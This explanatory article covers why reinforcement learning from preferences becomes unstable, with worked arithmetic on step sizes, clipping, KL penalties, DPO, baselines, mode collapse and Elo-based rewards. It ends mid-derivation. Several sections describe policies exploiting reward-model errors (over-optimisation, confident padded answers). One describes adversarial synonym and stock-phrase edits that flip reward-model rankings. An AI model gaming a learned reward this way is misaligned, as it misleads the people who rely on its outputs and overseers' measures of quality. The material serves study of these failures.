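# Training volatility in reinforcement learning from preferences: why policies collapse and how to choose step sizes and smoothing

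## How a policy is trained from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from preferences is a family of methods for training a machine-learning system when nobody can write down a score for good behaviour, but people can tell which of two behaviours is better. Engineers use it to make language models more helpful and less harmful, and researchers have used it on video games and simulated robots. When people supply the judgements, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The system being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response.

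Training repeats in a loop. The policy produces some behaviour, and a judge looks at two pieces of it and picks the better one. This judgement is a *comparison*, and it may be wrong or conflict with another judge's. From many comparisons, a program infers a *reward estimate*, a number for each behaviour, and a learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more estimated reward. The judge then compares behaviour from the changed policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a generic algorithm that alternates between reward learning and policy training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the two phases ran at the same time.

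Language-model developers often go through the cycle of collecting comparisons and training the policy only once or a few times. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, used 33,000 prompts with compared responses to estimate the reward, then 31,000 prompts to train the policy against that estimate. Meta documented five RLHF steps for its Llama 2 models.

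Step sizes and smoothing are hard to choose because training is a feedback loop. A few mistaken comparisons distort the reward estimate, the distorted estimate changes the policy, and the policy determines which outputs the judge compares next. The damage depends on how much each stage changes in response to new evidence.

### From comparisons to a reward

Nearly everyone turns comparisons into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each behaviour a reward r and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

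P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. Then exp(r_B − r_A) is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the judge should pick A with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 98% when A's reward is higher by 4. The model therefore allows for a judge who sometimes errs, most often when the rewards are close.

Fitting runs the formula backwards: the program looks for the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. If judges preferred A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best gap is about 1. If they preferred A in all 100, there is no best gap, because a larger one always fits slightly better and the estimate keeps growing for as long as training continues. For a small, fixed set of behaviours the estimate can be a list of ratings, much like the Elo ratings of chess players. A language model can produce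 far too many different responses for a list, so engineers train a *reward model*, commonly a language model whose last layer returns a single number. For each pair they minimise

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The slope of this loss determines how strongly one comparison changes the gap. Its size equals the probability that the current estimate gave to the opposite verdict. At a gap of 4, a comparison that agrees with the estimate has weight 0.018 and one that contradicts it has weight 0.982, so one reversed label on an obvious pair has as much weight as about 55 correct ones.

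Rewards of 2 and 1 give the same 73% as rewards of 102 and 101, because the formula uses only the difference. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes no prediction. For a language model, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, provided judges only compare responses to the same prompt. The scale is also arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by ten changes no prediction if the formula then divides every difference by ten. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their estimated rewards to zero mean and constant spread before training the policy on them. The choice of scale has practical consequences once a policy trains on the rewards.

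### From a reward to a policy update

The basic tool for the second half of the loop is the *policy gradient*. The algorithm samples actions from the policy, scores them, and shifts the policy's parameters θ so that good actions become more likely and bad ones less so:

θ ← θ + α · average of [ Adv · ∇ log π(action | situation) ].

Here π is the policy, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more probable. The learning rate α scales how far the parameters move. Adv is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action did than the policy's average in that situation. If four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, their average is 3, so their advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Subtracting the average makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without changing its expected value. It also makes the rewards' arbitrary zero point irrelevant,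 since adding 100 to every reward changes no advantage. But doubling every reward doubles every advantage, and with plain gradient steps the parameters then move twice as far. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method popular for reasoning models, divides the advantages by the spread of the group's rewards, which removes the effect of their scale too.

Generating behaviour is expensive, so practitioners like to take several gradient steps on each batch. By the second step the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps with the plain policy gradient often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, *proximal policy optimisation* or PPO, tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability now and its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximises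 the average of

min( ρ · Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · Adv ).

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.2, if an action that did well had probability 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 does not improve the objective any further. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects it. Schulman and colleagues tested this version on seven simulated robot tasks, using rewards from the simulator rather than comparisons. It scored 0.82 on average, compared with −0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The negative average was due to one task, a running robot called half cheetah.

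PPO's clip only loosely limits how far the policy can move. Every batch starts with ρ at 1, so the clip has no effect on the first gradient step, and if the learning rate is too high, that step can move ρ well past the boundary. The clip also doesn't prevent slow drift across batches. An action whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten successive batches goes from 0.10 to 0.62 without exceeding the limit.

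A different device restrains the drift. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the standard objective in RLHF subtracts it from the reward:

maximise E[ r ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E[ r ] is the average estimated reward, and π_ref is the *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. A large β keeps the policy near the reference. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, which Lambert calls the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10*. It multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy favors the higher-reward response 73 to 27 at β = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. Multiplying all rewards by ten at β = 1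 has the same effect as lowering β to 0.1, so a β copied from another project is of little use without the scale of that project's rewards.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) starts from that closed form. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the best policy: it is β · log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the common term cancels, because only differences count. What remains is a loss on the policy itself,

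loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ),

which needs no separate reward model and, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) stresses, no reinforcement learning. Take β = 0.1, and suppose training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 1 and lowered the rejected one's by 4, both relative to the reference. The bracket is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the implied chance of the right verdict is 62%, and the pair still pushes with weight 0.38. In its basic form DPO also cuts the loop, since it trains on a fixed set of comparisons and nobody judges what the new policy produces. Online variants put that step back.

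Developers can also replace the judge with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Using such a *verifiable reward* removes the first half of the loop and leaves the second half unchanged. Much recent experience with policy training comes from this setting. Findings about learning rates or clipping may well carry over to learned rewards, but findings about how long one can safely keep training are less likely to, because, as Lambert notes in the lecture, verifiable rewards are much less prone to exploitation than reward models.

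### Where the step sizes and the smoothing sit

A *step size*, broadly, is any setting that controls how far new evidence moves an estimate or a policy. *Smoothing* is any averaging or softening that reduces the effect of a single comparison, batch or update. Both occur throughout the training loop.

| Stage | Step size | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward estimate | Largest change in a rating after one comparison (K), or the reward model's learning rate and number of passes over the data | Softened labels; averages over several reward models |
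| Policy optimiser | Learning rate | Larger batches; the optimiser's running averages of past gradients |
| Limit on one update | Clip width c; gradient steps per batch | None of its own |
| Reference policy | β; how often the reference moves | Averages of the policy's weights over time |
| DPO | Learning rate and β | Softened labels |

Label smoothing treats "A is better" as, say, 90% likely instead of certain, so the gap between the two answers can't grow towards infinity, however many comparisons agree. Christiano and colleagues similarly assumed that one human judgement in ten was random. Gradient smoothing comes mostly from Adam, the usual optimiser, which steps along a running average of recent gradients and scales the step using a running average of their squares. Engineers usually smooth weights by merging, which averages the parameters of several checkpoints or separately trained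 models. Lambert calls merging a strong and simple tool but says it has no settled best practice.

The reference policy also has a step size, which is easy to miss. Most developers keep the reference fixed, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement-learning run. If they keep updating the reference as the policy trains, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but no longer limits how far it ends up from the original model.

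These settings are not interchangeable. If the reward estimate changes sharply after every refit, lowering the policy's learning rate doesn't steady the estimate and only makes the policy follow it more slowly. Even with a very steady reward estimate, the optimiser can still destabilise the policy by taking very large steps.

### What can go wrong

People describe a disappointing run as "unstable" in at least five different senses, and the remedies differ.

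*Volatility* means large swings in the reward estimate or in the policy's performance from one update to the next. A volatile run can still finish well. Some apparent volatility is only measurement noise. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 developers evaluated 14 models three times each and found a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.25 on the MATH benchmark. A one-point dip is therefore within the noise on GPQA but probably reflects a real change on MATH.

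*Policy collapse* is a drop in performance or in variety of behaviour that continued training does not reverse. The average score can stay good even when variety drops, for instance when a model gives nearly the same well-rated answer to every request.

*Slow convergence* results from overly cautious updates, which improve the policy too little per batch to justify the computing time. When judges keep supplying comparisons, a policy that barely changes also limits the data, because it keeps producing similar behaviour. The comparisons then cover a narrow range, and the reward estimate improves little outside it.

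That narrowness contributes to *overfitting of the reward estimate*. The reward model learns quirks of its training comparisons, including the mislabeled ones, and its accuracy on new comparisons falls while its accuracy on the training comparisons keeps rising. According to Lambert, the standard precaution is to train on the data for only one pass. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons will reveal overfitting before any policy has trained on the estimate.

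*Over-optimisation* is harder to catch because the estimated reward rises while true quality falls, so every curve the training program plots can look healthy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime where more proxy reward strictly means less true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting because an overfitted model does worse at the same task on new data, whereas an over-optimised policy does get better at earning the estimated reward, which was never quite the right target. A reward model can pass every test on held-back comparisons and still fail during policy training, since the policy moves on to behaviour unlike anything in those comparisons. A typical result is long, confident answers that score well with the reward model but help nobody.

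Measuring overoptimisation requires a second score for quality, besides the one the policy is trained to raise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy on its labels, and tracked both scores while the policy optimised the proxy. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then declined. In an experiment that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. At around 150,000 training samples, gains on the model that guided training stopped carrying over to the other. This check is easy to run but probably lenient, because both halves came from the same judges and any bias those judges shared would be in both models.

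The gold-model experiment relates true quality to how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a smaller learning rate mainly changes how long the policy takes to move that far. Smaller steps are a sensible first response to volatility, but they may only delay the decline caused by over-optimisation. True quality can still reach the same peak and then fall, even if the run looks smoother.

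## Why noisy rewards and large updates can collapse a policy

An image classifier trains on a fixed dataset, so the next batch can undo a bad update. In preference training, the policy generates the data it learns from, so a bad update also changes the next batch and can make a small error permanent.

Suppose a language model answers a medical question briefly and correctly half the time, and with confident padding the other half. An annotator in a hurry prefers a padded answer. This error can then grow in four steps.

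1. The reward model fits the mistaken comparison. If it has few other comparisons of this kind, nothing outweighs the mistake, and padded answers get the higher reward.
2. The policy update makes padding more common. A small update might take it from 50% to 52% of answers, and a very large one to 98%.
3. The updated policy writes the next answers that the judge compares. At 52%, about half of all random pairs contain one answer of each kind. At 98%, about 4 in 100 do.
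4. Only those mixed pairs can correct the mistake, because comparing one padded answer with another reveals nothing about padding versus brevity.

Policy training loses its signal in the same way. GRPO scores each response against the others in its group, and when 98% of responses are padded, 85% of groups of eight contain no brief answer. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the group has no effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic reward checks, notes that such groups are common even with a correct checker, and that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

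With a smaller update, the annotator would still have erred, but the policy would have kept producing brief answers long enough for later comparisons to outweigh the mistake.

### A two-action example

Some illustrative arithmetic, which comes from no experiment, shows how much the size of the update matters. Two actions start at even odds. The reward estimate wrongly favours the worse one, so each draw of it multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 the odds go 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the chance that the policy never draws the better action is

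1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 8/9 × … ≈ 0.21.

The terms approach 1 so fast that the product settles well above zero. The outcome depends almost entirely on the first few draws. If the first five all go to the worse action, the policy has a 94% chance of never trying the better one. With a factor of 1.5, the overall chance of never trying the better action drops to 9%, and with a factor of 1.1 it is about 0.01%.

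If each draw instead adds 1 to the odds of the worse action, they go 1, 2, 3, 4. The chance of having drawn only the worse action after n draws is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, or 1/(n + 1). This is 1% after 99 draws and keeps falling towards zero, so the policy is certain to draw the better action eventually, but that only helps if its reward is accurate.

### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this contrast into a general test. Imagine that the policy happens to draw the same action a at every step, forever, and that the learning algorithm updates on each draw. The *committal rate* measures how fast the probability of everything else shrinks. Formally, it is

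κ(a) = the supremum of all s ≥ 0 for which t^s · [1 − π_t(a)] stays bounded as t grows,

where π_t(a) is the probability of action a after t steps. When each draw adds 1 to the odds, 1 − π_t(a) shrinks like 1/t, so κ is 1. When each draw doubles them, it shrinks like 1/2^t, which is faster than any power of t, so κ is infinite. An algorithm that never changes the policy has a κ of 0.

The main theorem is that a policy converges to the best action with probability 1 only if κ is at most 1 for every worse action it might draw. The threshold comes from the same kind of infinite product as in the example. The chance of drawing action a at every step is the product of its probabilities at each step. This product stays above zero only if the probabilities of drawing any other action have a finite sum, which they do if they shrink like 1/t² but not if they shrink like 1/t.

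Mei and colleagues applied the test to two ways of computing an update. In both, the policy stores a score for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, a rule called *softmax*. If the policy draws action a and earns reward r, the ordinary policy gradient raises the score of a by α · r · (1 − π(a)), where α is the learning rate. The factor 1 − π(a) shrinks as a becomes more likely, so the odds of a grow by a roughly constant amount per draw and κ is 1.

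*Natural policy gradient* rescales the step to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. When the policy has one score per action, drawing action a with reward r raises its score by α · r / π(a), which is at least α · r. Every draw of a therefore multiplies its odds by at least exp(α · r), and κ is infinite. Even though the algorithm receives each action's true reward, an unlucky run of draws can, with positive probability, make it settle permanently on a worse action if that action's reward is positive.

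With exact gradients, the ranking reverses. Natural policy gradient converges exponentially fast, while the ordinary softmax gradient closes the gap to optimal performance only at a rate of 1/t. Mei and colleagues proved that when gradients are estimated from samples, a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which action is best cannot converge faster than 1/t without some risk of failure.

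They suggest this is why practitioners often need several random seeds, since PPO and similar methods descend from natural policy gradient. The link is plausible but loose, because they leave the effect of PPO's clipping open. They also show that running several copies and keeping the best one works well. If each run fails 21% of the time, three independent runs all fail about 1% of the time. With a learned reward, though, practitioners have to choose the best run using something other than the reward estimate that misled the runs.

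A low committal rate does not guarantee success. An algorithm that never updates passes the test and learns nothing.

### Baselines

The policy gradient subtracts a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each reward to get advantages. Engineers usually choose the baseline to make the gradient less noisy, but Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that it also affects whether the policy gets stuck.

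In one experiment, natural policy gradient chose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. Subtracting −1 gives the worse action a net reward of +1, so each time the policy samples that action, it becomes more likely to sample it again. At three increasing step sizes, with 100 runs each, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action. A second experiment, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, compared two baselines that gave equally noisy gradients. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, but none with the higher baseline did.

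Even the baseline that minimises noise can fail on that problem, because it can fall below 0.7, and then each draw of the second-best action reinforces that action. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 fixes this, but choosing one requires knowing the rewards in advance.

The policy's average reward is a more practical baseline. As the policy concentrates on one action, the average approaches that action's reward, so the advantage and the updates shrink towards zero. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that this baseline lowers the committal rate of natural policy gradient from infinity to 1 and makes convergence to the best action certain.

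| Baseline, with natural policy gradient | κ of a worse action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, all rewards positive | ∞ | Can lock onto a worse action |
| Policy's true average reward | 1 | Reaches the best action with probability 1 |
| Between the best and second-best rewards | 0 | Reaches the best action, but needs advance knowledge |
| Above the best reward | 0 | Wanders without settling |

Even when convergence is guaranteed, it can be very slow. In one simulation in the same paper, the best of 20 actions was worth 0.97, but the policy began with 88% of its probability on an action worth 0.95. The observed rewards were very noisy, and the policy took about 8 million updates to move away from the worse action. The proof for noisy rewards also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the policy settles.

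GRPO's group average estimates this baseline, which gives GRPO some protection against unlucky draws but much less against a wrong reward. If the reward estimate scores the worse response above the better one, the worse response is also above the average, so subtracting the average leaves its advantage positive.

Chung and colleagues offer another way to prevent collapse, by drawing actions from a separate distribution that gives every action a minimum probability. Training then keeps sampling the alternatives, and the policy converges for any bounded baseline. This is easy with three actions but impractical with all the possible responses of a language model, most of which are gibberish.

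### Noise, near-ties and neural networks

Mei and colleagues assumed that each action's observed reward has no noise, and called this a significant limitation. Later work has largely removed this assumption for the ordinary softmax gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved convergence under noisy rewards with a constant learning rate, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the guarantee to any constant learning rate, however large.

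The guarantee only concerns what happens eventually, so it doesn't justify taking large steps. In the additive version of the two-action example, if each draw adds 10 to the odds instead of 1, the chance that the policy has not yet drawn the better action is about 24% after a thousand draws and 12% after a million. That probability does go to zero, but too slowly to help in any realistic training run.

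Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, worked out how small the learning rate may need to be, given the gap between the best and second-best rewards. With two actions, a learning rate slightly below the gap is enough. With more actions, it may have to be as small as the gap squared, so a gap of 0.1 can require a learning rate near 0.01, ignoring constants. The hard case has two good actions that are almost tied and several bad ones. The policy soon abandons the bad actions, and noise in the first rewards decides which good action gets most of their probability. By the time the bad actions are gone, one good action has nearly all the probability, and it may be the slightly worse one. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm, but near-ties are common among language-model responses, so this case is worth worrying about.

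The risk of collapse is greatest early in training. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) points out that once the best action has a solid lead, the learning rate could increase greatly with little risk of losing that lead.

These theorems assume a separate score for each action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the arbitrary-learning-rate result, under certain conditions, to scores that are linear functions of an action's features, but such a model is still much simpler than a neural network. In a network, an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. A mistake can therefore spread to prompts where every comparison was correct, and correct comparisons elsewhere can help correct it.

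The evidence for neural networks is experimental. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained small networks to bid in a simulated auction, with rewards from the simulator. Some policies improved for a long time, and then their bids fell below the winning price. Every losing bid earns zero, so these policies had almost nothing left to learn from. Capping the length of each update prevented this collapse in every run of the simplest policy-gradient algorithm.

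The cap did not always prevent collapse in a version that relied on learned value estimates. Near one collapse, Kumar and colleagues found that bids just above the winning price had a true value of about 15 and losing bids about 10, while the learned estimates were about −5 and 0. Because the estimates ranked losing bids higher, the policy was learning to make them. Smaller steps would only have delayed this, as with over-optimisation.

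### When the reward estimate is wrong

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with a checker that sometimes errs. In its equations, the outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. While J is positive, errors slow learning but do not change where it ends up. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on Python problems with artificial checking errors, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as the equations predicted.

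If a checker reverses a share ε of its verdicts at random, J is 1 − 2ε, so with 20% reversals J is still 0.6, which leaves plenty of signal. This is less reassuring for preference training, for two reasons. First, the equations describe the average course of learning, so they leave out the unlucky draws on which the committal rate is based. Second, a reward model's errors are not random in this sense, because it gives the same text the same wrong score every time. It can be accurate overall while J is negative for one kind of response, and a policy that finds this kind of response will produce more of it.

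Recent evidence suggests that such weak spots lie close to ordinary text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four reward models, two of them from the high-scoring Skywork family, on pairs that each model had originally ranked correctly. In one test, GPT-4o repeatedly replaced words with synonyms where the reward was most sensitive, until the ranking flipped. Another test attached stock phrases to the answers. One reward model had correctly ranked August 2, 1776 above July 4 as the date when the Declaration of Independence was signed. It reversed this ranking when the right answer carried a warning that it might be harmful or misleading and the wrong one carried a note that it was helpful and safe.

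The stock-phrase test is less convincing than the synonym test, since a human reader might also mark down an answer that warns against itself. Neither test measures how often the reward model fails in normal use, because the researchers searched for edits that worked and kept the successes. But policy training also searches for wording that raises the reward, so it may well find some of the same edits. More careful annotators would not necessarily help, because the reward model can learn the wrong thing from correct labels.

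The same paper describes a partial repair. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, made the altered pairs much easier to detect. For the larger Skywork model on a harmlessness dataset, a classifier detected synonym edits with 95% accuracy using these features, but only 51%, about chance, using the raw activity. A learned correction to the reward then restored the right ranking in 81% of the stock-phrase cases but only 21% of the synonym cases. The researchers have not yet tested the correction during policy training.

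### Losing variety without any noise

A policy can also narrow when the reward is exactly right and there is no sampling noise. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies tasks with several equally good final answers. It defines *outcome-level mode collapse* as a policy producing only one or a few of these answers after training.

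For a softmax policy that follows the exact gradient of the average reward, they derived

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · Adv_i − p_j · Adv_j,

where p_i is the current probability of outcome i and Adv_i is its advantage. Each advantage counts in proportion to how common the outcome already is. Suppose outcomes A and B both earn 1 and outcome C earns 0, and the policy produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But the update signal is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B. A pulls ahead of B although it is no better, and its larger share then increases its lead. Rad and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model of GRPO, where the correct answer that starts out most common eventually crowds out the other correct ones.

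Sinha and colleagues' claim that the collapse is inevitable, whatever the optimiser, is stronger than the equation supports. As C disappears, the advantages of A and B shrink towards zero and the drift slows, so the collapse is much slower than the exponential one they describe. With exact natural policy gradient, A and B would gain equal amounts and their ratio would never change. A KL penalty also helps, because the best policy under it keeps equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as the reference policy.

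Policies still collapsed in the experiments. In a grid world with two equally rewarded goals, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training, but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite a bonus for random behaviour.

The remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. If six of eight responses give answer A and two give B, and both answers are correct, the rewards become 1/0.75 = 1.33 for A and 1/0.25 = 4 for B. The average over the eight responses is 2, so B now has a positive advantage and A a negative one. In theory, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. The method needs a minimum value for the frequency so that very rare outcomes don't produce enormous rewards.

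Sinha and colleagues tested it on a 4-billion-parameter language model, using puzzles that have several valid solutions and can be checked automatically. The share of valid solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. In a drug-design task, it raised the number of distinct molecules above a strict quality threshold from 418 to 1,580 with the same number of evaluations.

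None of these tests used rewards learned from comparisons, where the method would be harder to apply because it depends on identifying which responses amount to the same outcome. Eight essays on one prompt will normally all differ, so each has a frequency of 1/8 and the scaling changes nothing unless someone first groups them by meaning. The method also multiplies the reward of any rare response, including a bad one that the reward model has mistakenly scored highly.

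## Choosing the step of a rating-based reward

A mistaken comparison affects the policy only through the reward estimate, so the first way to limit the damage is to keep the estimate's steps small. The effect of step size is easiest to see when the estimate is a list of ratings, because a single setting then controls how far one comparison moves the ratings.

### The Elo update as a gradient step

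Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the best-known rating system for chess. It predicts the result of a game between A and B from their ratings R. A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/η)).

After the game, A's rating changes by

K · (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The scale η is 400 in chess. The step K is the most that one game can change a rating, and Fenner, Levene and Loizou (2011), in *A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings*, put its usual range at 10 to 30.

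Suppose A has a rating of 1600, B has 1500, and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.64, so A gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat.

This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. Multiplying every rating by ln 10/η turns the expected score into σ(r_A − r_B), and the update becomes

r_A ← r_A + h · (S − E), with h = K · ln 10 / η.

Ratings in these units are log-odds. The factor S − E is the slope of the log-probability of the result with respect to r_A, so Elo is stochastic gradient descent on the usual reward-model loss, with one comparison per step, one parameter per item and a learning rate of h. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, proves that the update is an exact gradient step only for this logistic expected score. Elo's 1978 book used a Gaussian curve, for which the update only approximates a gradient step.

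The effect of K depends on the scale η. Szczecinski points out that anyone who doubles the scale must also double K to keep the same behaviour. A K of 32 gives a step of h = 0.184 in log-odds units at the chess scale of 400, but half that at a scale of 800. According to Szczecinski, steps below 0.1 in these units usually work well, which in chess means a K below about 17.

### Ratings as rewards: ERRL

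*ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (Ju, Hei and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) trained policies on ratings of this kind. Its method, ERRL, rates each *trajectory*, the record of one complete game, as if it were a chess player.

1. The policy plays, and a judge compares two of its trajectories.
2. The Elo formulas give each trajectory's expected score and its rating change, K(S − E).
3. ERRL divides that change equally over the trajectory's time steps. If there are L of them, a neural network's score for each step should move by K(S − E)/L.
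4. PPO trains the policy on the scores of individual steps.

To allow for games of different lengths, ERRL multiplies η by the average trajectory length. With η = 0.01 and an average of 2,000 steps, the scaled η is 20 rating points. ERRL sets K to 0.04 times this value, or 0.8 points. If the two trajectories start with equal ratings, the winner gains 0.4 points, or 0.0002 per time step.

Ju and colleagues justify equal division statistically. They assume that the errors in the scores of different time steps are independent and follow a logistic distribution, then look for the most probable set of changes that adds up to K(S − E). Equal changes are the most probable because the distribution has a single symmetric peak and its logarithm is concave. A blunder in a won game therefore gets as much credit as the winning shot. An action ends up with a high score only if it appears in winning trajectories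 more often than in losing ones.

Under the published equations, the effective step may be far smaller than K suggests. The network estimates a long-run score G at each time step, and a trajectory's rating is the sum of G_t − γG_(t+1), where the discount factor γ is 0.99. Raising every G by δ raises each of these differences by only 0.01δ, except the last, which rises by δ. Over 2,000 steps, the trajectory's rating rises by about 21δ instead of 2,000δ, which is about 1% of the intended Elo change. A network that generalises between similar frames won't follow this arithmetic exactly.

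### The ablation on Pong

Ju and colleagues tested five values of η on Pong. They kept PPO's learning rate at 1×10⁻⁴ and set K to 0.04η each time.

| η | Largest change per time step | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | Above the acceptable range: large swings, possible collapse |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | Upper end of the acceptable range |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | Acceptable; the default |
| 0.005 | 0.0002 | Lower end of the acceptable range |
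| 0.001 | 0.00004 | Below the acceptable range: slow, with a risk of overfitting |

The middle column follows from K = 0.04η, for a trajectory of average length. When training converged, games settled at 2,100 to 2,400 time steps regardless of η. Ju and colleagues conclude that η affects whether and how fast the policy learns, but not what it learns. Their evidence for overfitting is thin because they show learning curves but do not measure overfitting separately.

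Across four Atari games, ERRL generally did better than the baselines, including ordinary PPO, which learned little from a reward that arrived only at the end of a game. But all the preferences came from scripted rules. In Pong, the trajectory with the better score won. Equal positive scores were a draw, and in any other tie the longer game won. Ju and colleagues say experts' mistakes are one reason preference training is unstable, but their rules never mislabelled a pair, so they did not test the range of 0.005 to 0.05 with noisy labels.

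### Two opposite statements about η

Just before presenting these results, Ju and colleagues say the opposite, that a smaller η makes training faster and more volatile and a larger η makes it slower and steadier. Algebra that they do not give shows how both statements can be right, but about different experiments.

If K stays fixed, a small η does bring volatility, because the log-odds step h = K · ln 10/η grows as η shrinks. With K at 32, cutting η from 400 to 100 raises h from 0.18 to 0.74. Each comparison then changes the predicted win probabilities much more, so the ratings adapt faster and fluctuate more.

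In the ablation, though, K changed with η. The ratio K/η was always 0.04, so h was 0.092 in all five runs, the same as K = 16 in chess. If the ratings are stored in a table and all start equal, any given sequence of comparisons produces exactly the same win probabilities at η = 0.1 as at η = 0.001. Only the rewards differ, and they are 100 times larger at η = 0.1. (Discounting shrinks the step by the same factor in every run, so it doesn't affect this comparison.) On this analysis, the experiment tested how PPO responds to the scale of its rewards and provides no evidence about the best step for the ratings.

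The scale of the rewards need not have mattered, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor in a single loss and many PPO programs standardise the advantages in each batch. One likely reason it did is PPO's value estimate, which predicts future reward. Its squared error grows 100-fold when rewards grow 10-fold, and if the value estimate shares layers with the policy, the gradient from this error can be much larger than the policy's own.

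A very small η causes a separate problem when a network supplies the ratings, because the network's initial outputs are arbitrary and do not shrink with η. Suppose two trajectories of 2,000 steps start 4 rating points apart from initialisation alone. At η = 0.1, the working scale is 200 points and the higher-rated trajectory's expected score is 51%, so the gap hardly matters. The expected score rises to 61% at η = 0.01 and 99% at η = 0.001. In the last case, K is only 0.08 points, so the lower-rated trajectory would have to win about 30 comparisons in a row to draw level. Until then, PPO trains on the arbitrary gap as if it were a preference. That would explain slow learning at small η, and perhaps some of what looked like overfitting.

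A practitioner should therefore choose h and the reward scale separately. The range of 0.005 to 0.05 is for the reward scale in one training program at one policy learning rate. Standardising the rewards before policy training, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes most of the dependence on η. Initialising the network's last layer to zero makes all initial ratings equal, which avoids the saturated expected scores.

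### Volatility against speed

How large h should be depends on a trade-off that a short derivation makes precise. Suppose a judge compares two equally good responses over and over, and each wins half the time. Let d be the gap between their ratings in log-odds units. Each comparison moves both ratings, so d changes by 2h(S − E). For small gaps E is about 1/2 + d/4, which gives

new d = (1 − h/2) · d ± h,

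with plus and minus equally likely. An old error shrinks by the factor 1 − h/2 at each comparison, so it falls to about a third of its size after 2/h comparisons. Meanwhile every comparison adds a random kick of size h. The variance V of the gap settles where the shrinking and the kicks balance:

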